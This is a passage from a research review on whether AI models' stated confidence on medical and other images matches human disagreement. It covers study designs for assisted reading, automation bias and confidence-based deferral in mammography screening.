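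In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) followed nearly the same procedure with eight image classifiers. They used the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10H and 3,572 faces from FER+, where up to ten people per face each chose one of eight emotions. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. In the table, "agree" means that all the people, or all eight models, gave the same answer.

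| People | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Disagree | Agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Agree | Disagree | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi are most concerned about the second row, because no rule based on the models' agreement would send those images to a person. The 50.4% is much less alarming than it looks, because one dissenting vote among about 50 counts as disagreement, and people sometimes press the wrong button. If each of 51 people made a random slip 2% of the time, at least one would dissent on 64% of clear images, which is the same as the share of CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed in the study. Some of that disagreement is real, but Stutz and colleagues, using the same votes, counted only 178 images on which people tended to disagree.

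The FER+ result is harder to attribute to slips. With ten people and the same 2% rate, slips would affect only 18% of images, but people disagreed on 72%. The models did agree less often on the disputed faces, with all eight giving the same answer on 46% of them, compared with 81% of the faces that people agreed about. But that 46% is still 1,195 disputed faces on which the models showed no sign of doubt.

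A study can avoid the slip problem by counting an image as contested only if at least a fifth of the readers dissent, then repeating the table with other cut-offs. On a panel of five, one reader's slip is enough to meet that cut-off, so requiring two dissenting votes is safer.

### The dermatology study

The eight classifiers were fairly small and produced class probabilities. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* instead tested the confidence that general-purpose models state in words or numbers. Its images came from SCIN, a collection of photographs people took of their own skin problems. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

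The study compared the models with individual dermatologists by a leave-one-out protocol:

1. Set aside one of the three dermatologists.
2. Combine the other two lists, giving one point for a first choice, a half for a second and a third for a third.
3. Compare the set-aside dermatologist's list with the other two.
4. Cut the model's list to the same length and compare it with the same two.
5. Repeat with each of the other dermatologists set aside, and average the results.

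Cutting the list matters because a model that offers three diagnoses has more chances to match than a dermatologist who offers one.

The protocol requires knowing which dermatologist gave each diagnosis, but the public data combines all three dermatologists' lists into one. Each list is ordered from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence marks the start of the next list. This method separated the lists for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had judged clear enough to grade. Those 78 cases were harder than the rest, with more diagnoses per case and lower confidence.

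The table gives the results when the models saw only the photographs.

| Match with the two remaining dermatologists | Set-aside dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice is on either list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
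| First choice is the pair's combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini agreed with the dermatologists about as well as they agreed with each other on the two strictest measures, and slightly less well on the other two. The 234 comparisons come from only 78 patients, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Claude's figures are somewhat too low because about a tenth of its diagnoses used wording that didn't map to any of SCIN's categories and were counted as wrong. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details improved Claude's results and worsened Gemini's on all four measures.

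The results on confidence cover all 318 cases, since they don't depend on who gave which diagnosis. The models' average confidence in their first choice was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly varied from case to case. The correlation between a model's confidence and the dermatologists' average confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model's confidence was low would therefore miss most of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

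Across all the diagnoses a model listed, those with higher confidence ratings were more likely to appear on a dermatologist's list. Even diagnoses rated 5 out of 5 appeared there only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The ratings seem to have been better at separating a model's first choice from its third than at separating easy cases from hard ones.

Because of cost, the study tested only cheap and mid-priced models. It describes its results as a minimum for what AI can do. That is plausible for diagnosis but less clearly true for confidence, because a more accurate model may also give high confidence ratings to everything. Price was a poor guide to accuracy among the three models tested, since the cheapest, Gemini, was the most accurate.

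### Disagreement and doubt are different signals

The dermatology study measured difficulty by how sure the dermatologists were, whereas Singh and Pakrashi measured it by how far people's answers differed. An image can be difficult by one measure but not by the other. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues showed five people a photograph and a sentence, and asked whether the photograph supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Each person also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and explained their answer. The same people judged the same sentences against a written caption.

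Across 225 photographs, average confidence was 5.41 when all five people agreed and 4.76 when they split three to two. Even on the split items, people were on average closer to certainty than to the middle of the scale, and many were confident in opposite answers. Seeing the photograph instead of the caption did not reliably reduce disagreement, which fell on 63 items and rose on 85.

Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 open models. For photographs, the median correlation between a model's entropy and human uncertainty, measured by votes or by confidence, was only 0.147. The photographs showed everyday scenes and the participants were not medical experts, so the exact figures won't carry over to radiology. The distinction between votes and confidence probably will, which is a good reason to collect both from an expert panel.

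| Votes | Experts are confident | Experts are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | The case is probably clear | The evidence is weak but points one way |
| Split | They may use different definitions, or some may have overlooked something | The image probably doesn't contain the answer |

High confidence from a model is most worrying in the bottom right cell. In the bottom left cell, it might be justified if the model has detected something that some of the experts overlooked.

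### Hiding the image

A model's confidence can reflect the image only if it changes when the image does. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions with the image blank, covered or missing. If half the cases are positive, confidence in a yes-or-no answer should fall to about 50%.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, came close to this with 58 microscope images of breast tissue. Six models classified each one as malignant or benign, first from the image and then from a mask that showed only where some of the cell nuclei were. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%, below the 55.2% a model would get by always answering "benign". Average confidence fell less, from 79.8 to 67.6. With the image, the models were 5.6 points more confident when right than when wrong, but this difference disappeared with the mask.

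The models' confidence fell when they lost evidence, but not enough. Their accuracy shows that they got nothing useful from the mask, so the fact that it wasn't blank doesn't justify their remaining confidence.

Other models did worse on this kind of test. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models by replacing mammograms with a blank image, an unrelated photograph or nothing, and offering "none of the above" as an answer. The models' confidence did not fall. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found a related problem. When asked about images that nobody had attached, the models on average described visual details without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time.

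Blanking the whole image has a drawback, which Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three models that normally used the image answered "no" or declined to answer, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct. Swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label is more informative, because the model still has a real X-ray to interpret. After such a swap, the three models and a conventional classifier gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly, although that answer was now wrong.

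Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area in which a radiologist had marked the finding. Models were not more confident in the correct answers that depended on this area. Qwen3-VL, for example, had an average confidence of 82% in answers that changed when the area was covered and 94% in answers that stayed the same. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because answers held with low confidence are easier to overturn and signs of disease can extend beyond the marked area. Two radiologists took the same test, and covering the area changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Studies should therefore show human readers some of the covered images too, to measure how much confidence they lose.

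Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Recognising that an image is missing is much easier than recognising that a heart is on the border of normal size, so a model could report no confidence on a blank image and still report 95% confidence on every image that experts disagree about.

### When a model is right to be sure

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a model may have good reason to be sure when people are split. Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed but the models did not, only eight were misclassified by a majority of the models. High confidence was justified on nearly all of these images, and a model that imitated human doubt would have been less useful. On FER+, the corresponding figure was 103 of 1,195, or about 9%, though the correct answer there was itself decided by a majority vote among people.

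Singh and Pakrashi reply that this defence works only when someone knows the truth. In practice, people rely on a model's confidence because they don't know it. This is a good reason to check the confidence before relying on it, but it doesn't make human disagreement the right standard. A low correlation with the votes shows that the model's uncertainty differs from people's, but not which is better.

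An independent outcome can show whether a model's confidence is justified when experts disagree. Suppose a model gives at least 90% confidence on 50 X-rays for which five radiologists split three to two about a nodule, and all 50 patients then have a CT scan. If the model is right in 45 cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 79% to 96%, and its confidence is probably justified. If it is right in 30, the interval is 46% to 72%, and it is overconfident. The intervals don't overlap, so even 50 cases are enough to distinguish these two results.

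To avoid verification bias, the CT scans must cover all such patients or a random sample of them. Researchers should also check the model's "yes" and "no" answers separately, because a model that always answers "no" will score well if few of the patients have a nodule. The model's confidence should fall when the relevant part of the image is covered. If it doesn't, the model's certainty can't come from something in the image that the radiologists missed.

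None of the studies in this section has outcomes of this kind for contested medical images. The dermatology study compared the models only with dermatologists' opinions, and it acknowledges that this doesn't show that the models are overconfident in an absolute sense. It did find that the models' confidence was nearly the same on easy and difficult cases, which would be justified only if they were about equally accurate on both.

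Where no better test exists, researchers can show new experts the cases that split the first panel and point out the area of the image that seems to have decided the model's answer, without revealing the answer or that it came from an AI. If most of the new experts agree with the model, the first panel probably overlooked something. If they split again, the disagreement is likely to be about the image or the definition. For questions such as which emotion a face expresses, even this test may not identify a correct answer, and 95% confidence can only mean that 95% of people would agree, which researchers can test by asking more people.

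## Testing how readers use a model's stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated rating helps patients only if the person who sees it uses it well. A radiologist can ignore it, follow it too closely or misunderstand it. An assisted-reading study tests this by having the same readers interpret cases with and without the model's output.

### Three conditions

To find out what the confidence adds, a study needs three conditions:

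1. the image alone
2. the image and the model's answer, such as "fracture"
3. the image, the answer and the confidence, such as "fracture, 60% sure"

A study can test readers under three conditions: without the model's output, with its answer, and with both its answer and its stated confidence. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the answer, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the confidence. A study with only the first and third can't separate these effects.

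Suppose a model is 95% sure on 60 cases and right on 57 of them, and 60% sure on another 40 and right on 24. A radiologist who always copied the model would get 81 of the 100 right. If she is right 75% of the time on both groups of cases, and copies only the 95% answers and judges the other 40 herself, she gets 87 right, six more than by always copying. But if the model's uncertain cases are also hard for her, and she is right on only 60% of them, she gets 81 again and gains nothing from using the stated confidence. This is another reason to report contested and clear cases separately.

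A useful extra condition randomly shuffles the same confidence figures among the cases. Readers who do equally well with the shuffled figures are not using the information in the original ones.

### What each design confounds

| Design | What can distort the result |
|---|---|
| Sequential (both answers in one sitting) | A second look can change an answer by itself, and a reader may defend the first answer |
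| Crossover (balanced order, with weeks between readings) | Readers may remember cases, and their answers vary from one day to another |
| Fixed order: everyone reads alone first and with the model weeks later | Practice or a change in threshold can look like an effect of the model |

Whether readers see the model's score from the start or only after giving their own answer can affect how much the model seems to help. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) had three radiologists assess 500 breast ultrasound cases. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.75 alone, 0.78 when they revised their answers after seeing an AI's score, and 0.82 four weeks later, when they saw the score from the start. The AI alone scored 0.86. The radiologists may have gained less from the later score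 because people are slow to give up an answer they have committed to, but they all did the sequential readings first, so practice could explain part of the difference.

With three conditions, researchers can divide the cases into three sets and hold three sessions. Each set appears under a different condition in each session, and the order varies between readers.

### What to record besides the AUC

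AUC can stay the same while readers improve on some cases and do worse on others. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, counted both kinds of change. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the assisted session, the students answered, saw the answer and confidence of a deliberately mediocre AI, and answered again. The researchers scored the students' answers against the labels in a public collection and against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The panel judged 23 of the images indeterminate.

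| Images | Reference | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Public labels | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| 23 indeterminate | Public labels | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| 27 clear | Public labels | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| 27 clear | Panel | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Most of the apparent benefit came from 23 images that the panel could not classify. The AI had been trained on the same collection, so on those images it steered students towards the collection's labels. When the researchers counted all 23 as negative, or all 23 as positive, assisted and unassisted accuracy no longer differed significantly. The panel was also a weak reference, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the full grading scale. The study therefore shows that the benefit depended on the reference, but it does not show which reference was right.

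A reader's confidence can change even when their answer doesn't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output, but changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. Their confidence mostly rose. A second look without the AI might have had the same effect, but the study didn't test this.

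A rise in readers' confidence is useful only if it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI support raised confidence in both. This made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence for students and general dentists, while dental radiologists kept a clearer separation. Comparing each reader's type 2 AUC with and without the model would measure how the model changes this separation.

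Researchers can also check how much accuracy rises with confidence. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) used a scale on which accuracy should rise by 10 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. For radiologists without AI support, it rose by only 5.1 percentage points.

Reading time is simple to record but easy to misinterpret. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms alone and then, after a month's break, read them again with AI. They were faster with AI by an average of 8 to 20 seconds per case, depending on experience, but some of that difference may have come from having already read the same cases.

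### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used three designs to reduce such problems. The 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI's probability for each finding. In the first design, no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In the second, radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, they read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then with it. The results were similar across the designs.

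The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the reference. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI slowed them by about 4%, whereas Goh and colleagues found time savings.

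The average hid gains in some cases and losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a probability near the middle of the scale. The AI also helped when they had been unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

An uncertain prediction would not harm a reader who knew how to use it. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists count the same evidence twice. They describe a belief by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the version of their model that best fits the data is roughly

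new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × (AI's log-odds − base rate's log-odds)

Suppose that 10% of patients have a hazy patch in the lung. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. A well-calibrated AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow, so it has added no new information and she should stay at 30%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, she will count it as further evidence of disease, because 30% is well above the base rate. Under the formula, she would move to 40%. With full weight on both terms, she would move to 62%. Giving the AI too little weight therefore reduces her error in this case, but it also makes her underuse the AI's estimate when it does contain new information.

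These weights describe the average radiologist, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of public data on radiologists, suggests that among people with similar unassisted accuracy, those whose confidence is closer to their accuracy gain more from AI. Knowing when you are likely to be wrong presumably makes it easier to decide when to take advice.

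Agarwal and colleagues used an AI first published in 2019. Newer ones may be more accurate, but double counting can still occur with any model that reads the same image as the radiologist. The experiment also had no condition that showed the AI's answer without a probability, so we can't tell from it whether hiding the number would have worked better.

### When the model is confidently wrong

If a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, researchers need about 240 such answers to find 12 errors. To test for automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment, they therefore usually select or invent errors.

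Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct BI-RADS category.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
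|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones. Having radiologists also read images without any suggestion would separate the two effects. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

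Experience protected readers better against poor AI estimates in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which 20 trainees assessed 15 invented breast cases. They recommended the right management in 84.0% of readings when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. The rate for advanced trainees barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%), which implies that the rate for beginners fell from about 77% to 45%.

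People follow bad human advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. The label may still affect confidence. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a 7-point scale when they thought the advice came from an AI.

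A July 2026 study in *Radiology* tested readers with a real AI's mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten people read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy women whose mammograms the AI had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example, six of the ten would have recalled a healthy woman when reading alone, but only two would have done so after seeing the AI's three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%.

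Both changes amount to fewer recalls, and everyone read without the AI first, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Results on cancers that the AI marked correctly would help distinguish these explanations, because general reluctance would lower sensitivity on those too. Eye tracking somewhat supports automation bias, since readers looked slightly less often at the images of missed cancers when they had the AI (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47).

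A better test gives some readers a right suggestion and others a wrong one for the same case, so that case difficulty can't explain the difference in their accuracy. It also varies the stated confidence, because readers who use it well should reject a wrong suggestion more often at 60% than at 95%. But if errors are equally common at both levels, readers may learn that the confidence is meaningless. Errors should therefore be rarer at 95% than at 60%, as they would be with a calibrated model.

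### How to display the confidence

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered both the AI's confidence and a heatmap of suspicious areas essential. But doctors don't necessarily respond to the AI's confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Agreement with the diagnosis mattered far more, with trust averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. Trust scores don't measure decisions, but these clinicians seem to have judged the AI mainly by whether it matched their own opinion.

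The scale can also mislead readers. Baltay and colleagues displayed confidence as |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the model's probability of arthritis, so a probability of 50% appeared as 0% confidence and 60% as 20%. A student who saw "positive, 20%" could easily conclude that the AI was probably wrong. The researchers did not test how students understood the figure. A clearer display might be "Of 100 patients with this rating, 60 had arthritis", using data from patients like those in the clinic.

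Adding an explanation to an AI's answer risks making people more confident without making them more accurate. This happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants got 37.0% of a set of hard problems right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. The test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

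DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and an answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. The explanations often made lay people more confident in the wrong answer. Explanations did not significantly change doctors' accuracy, but doctors' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Researchers should therefore test a display on the people who will use it.

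These results concern explanations, or compare high ratings with low ones. They leave open whether adding a confidence figure to an answer improves decisions.

### Why more agreement does not prove more accuracy

Two readers who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make errors independently will agree on 68% of them. If both start copying a model that is right on 75%, they will agree on every case but be less accurate.

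In the ultrasound study, the correlation between pairs of radiologists was 0.42 to 0.55 when they read alone and 0.62 to 0.75 when they saw the AI's score from the start. The correlation between one radiologist's two unaided readings was 0.53 to 0.60, so two radiologists who saw the score agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with themselves when reading unaided. Accuracy also rose, because the AI was more accurate than all three radiologists, but a less accurate AI could have produced the same agreement.

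Agreement and accuracy also rose together in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*. Kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The evidence of improvement is the average AUC of the three junior clinicians, which rose from 0.735 to 0.818.

Researchers can detect shared errors by calculating agreement among readers separately for cases the model got wrong. If agreement rises on those cases because more readers give the model's answer, the readers are following the model's mistakes. Researchers should also run this check on contested cases.

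### Reading in a study and reading in practice

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025), a review from Oxford, found 34 MRMC studies that compared cancer diagnosis with and without AI. When 23 of them were pooled, sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with cancer, that would mean 12 more cancers found and 45 fewer false alarms.

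The studies are weaker than these figures suggest. There were concerns about bias in half of them, and the median number of readers per study was 5.5. Four had no washout period because readers revised their first answers, and another four did not report how they handled repeated readings. On average, 49% of the patients had cancer.

Critics of such studies object that people read differently when disease is common, no patient is at risk and they know that researchers are watching. Prevalence affects both the threshold for recall and what readers learn about the model. In the July mammography study, 14 of the AI's 20 negative suggestions were wrong. If instead 6 in 1,000 women had cancer and a model had 90% sensitivity and specificity, only about one in 1,500 of its negative answers would be wrong, so readers might check them less carefully than they did in the study. About 95% of its alarms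 would be false, so readers might also learn to dismiss them.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for the AI's failure to help. But similar accuracy doesn't show that radiologists treat an AI's advice the same way when a mistake could harm a patient.

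A hospital could test this directly by randomly showing or hiding the confidence figure during routine work, recording readers' decisions before and after they see the AI's output, and following up the patients. Such a trial would measure everyday use well, but it would include too few confident errors to study how readers respond to them. At a rate of one wrong answer per 1,500 negatives, collecting 30 errors would take about 45,000 negative answers, so researchers would still need archived cases.

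## Using a model's confidence to decide which images people read

A hospital can show a model's confidence to readers, and can also use it to decide which images they read. The model handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the others to a person, which is called deferral. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. Deferral relies more on the confidence rating than assisted reading does, because a person may never look at the cases the model keeps.

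### The procedure

1. Choose an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the class probabilities or the disagreement between repeated answers.
2. Set a threshold on one group of patients, then test it unchanged on another.
3. Decide who reads the deferred cases, how many readers each one gets, and whether they see the model's answer.
4. Measure the errors among the cases the model kept, and the errors of the model and the readers together across all cases.

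Letting a model keep the cases it is confident about can save radiologists work but raise the overall error rate. Suppose a model keeps 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 12 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. Radiologists read the other 400 and get 60 wrong, so the combined error rate is 7.2%. If the radiologists would have made only eight errors on the 600 cases the model kept, their error rate on all 1,000 would have been slightly lower, at 6.8%. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) doesn't count deferred images as correct, because they still need a diagnosis and the person who gives it can be wrong.

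Thresholds need testing on separate data because one that looks safe on one set of patients can fail on the next. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained models to dismiss mammograms that clearly showed no cancer. They set the threshold on a fifth of the cases in a Canadian dataset, aiming to catch 98% of cancers. That fifth contained only about 30 cancers, so reaching 98% meant missing none of them. On the remaining cases, a model trained in the ordinary way fell short of both the 98% target and an easier 95% target.

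A model that Shafie and colleagues had trained specifically for dismissal met both targets. At the stricter one, it dismissed 19.7% of the 4,797 test cases. They also calculated an upper limit for the share of dismissed patients who had cancer, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for small counts. The limit was 0.70% with 99% confidence, which would result from one cancer among about 947 dismissed patients. About 2.5% of the test cases were cancers, several times the rate in ordinary screening. Where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, an upper limit of 0.70% would offer little reassurance.

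### Reading a curve of error against the share kept

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the confidence threshold. Researchers sort the cases by the model's confidence, highest first, and calculate the error rate among the first 1%, the first 2% and so on up to all of them. The horizontal axis is the share of cases kept (coverage), and the vertical axis is the error rate among them (risk).

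*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the counts for a classifier that got 708 of 10,000 images wrong, with the images sorted by entropy. The last column shows the error rate among only the images added since the previous row.

| Images kept | Errors among them | Error rate among kept images | Error rate among the images just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
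| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% | 42.7% |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. Increasing the number of images the model reads from 8,000 to 9,000 raises the overall error rate to only 3.1%, but the model gets nearly one in five of the added images wrong. If people would get 10% of those wrong, they should read them instead. The model should still read the previous thousand if people would also get 10% of those wrong, because its own error rate there is 5.5%.

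If the score carried no information about errors, the curve would be flat at 7.1%. A perfect score would hold the curve at zero until the model had kept 92.9% of the images. A curve that starts high on the left means that some of the model's most confident answers are wrong. The far left is also the noisiest part of the curve, since one error in the first 50 images gives an error rate of 2%.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence, and it can hide differences at the threshold a hospital would use. In *ShiftGuard*, the most trusted half of the images contained 34 errors when ranked by a score that combined three signals, compared with 8 when ranked by entropy alone, but the two scores performed almost equally when the model kept 90% of the images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware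 Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the results of several separately calibrated models can change the area, because a rating of 90% may not mean the same thing in each.

Some papers instead plot generalized risk, the share of all images that the model both kept and got wrong. When the model keeps 5,000 images, this is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. Generalized risk falls automatically as the model keeps fewer images and reaches zero if it keeps none, so papers should always report it with the share of images kept.

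### The Dutch mammography study

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. Researchers have therefore tried to leave the easier images to AI. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an early German study in which Christian Leibig's team used data from nearly 1.2 million mammograms to estimate that this could cut the workload by up to 70%.

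Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the AI decides only when it is certain. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, done in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were interval cancers, diagnosed after a screening examination that found nothing.

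The AI detected suspicious regions, estimated the probability that each was cancer and combined the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* compares eight measures of the AI's uncertainty. Some came directly from the AI's probability, and others from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answer changes. Each measure used either the most suspicious region or all regions.

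They divided the women into two equal groups and used the first to set two thresholds, one for the cancer score and one for uncertainty. If uncertainty was high, two radiologists would read the examination whatever its score. If it was low, the AI's score alone determined whether the woman was recalled. The researchers chose the thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. Three of the eight uncertainty measures allowed thresholds that met these conditions. The best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. This entropy is highest when the probability is near 50%.

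The table shows the results in the second group.

| Strategy | Examinations that radiologists read | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI clears low scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | Similar to double reading | Similar to double reading |
| AI decides everything | 0% | Similar to double reading | 52.8 |

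The uncertainty measure separated the AI's stronger answers from its weaker ones. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations classed as certain and 0.87 on the others. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000), so the certain group was not simply made up of healthy women.

The gap between 61.9% and 91.1% is less clear evidence for measuring uncertainty, because only the first rule let the AI recall women by itself. It made 19.0% of all recalls under that rule, whereas the second rule only let it clear women. A fairer comparison would let the AI use two cut-offs on its ordinary score, clearing women below the lower one and recalling women above the higher one.

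In the group where the AI was certain, it caught 85.4% of cancers and double reading caught 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained only about 77 cancers, too few to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

The study was retrospective, and its reference standard combined the original double reading, with a further opinion when needed, and two years of follow-up. This leaves some verification bias in the radiologists' favour, because a woman whom only the AI would have recalled counted as a false alarm unless a cancer appeared within two years. For the deferred cases, the study reused decisions that radiologists had made years earlier while reading the full mixture of easy and hard images, so we can't tell from these data how they would have read the deferred cases alone. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's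 machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

Only one cancer that screening had found would have been missed because the AI was confidently wrong. The first radiologist to read the 52-year-old woman's images saw nothing abnormal, the second thought them suspicious, and arbitration led to her recall. The AI gave the case a score of 30 and classed its prediction as certain. One case can't establish a pattern, but deferral should send cases like this, where radiologists disagree, to people.

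### What MASAI tested

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence about patients, but it tested a different rule. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The AI rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

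| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
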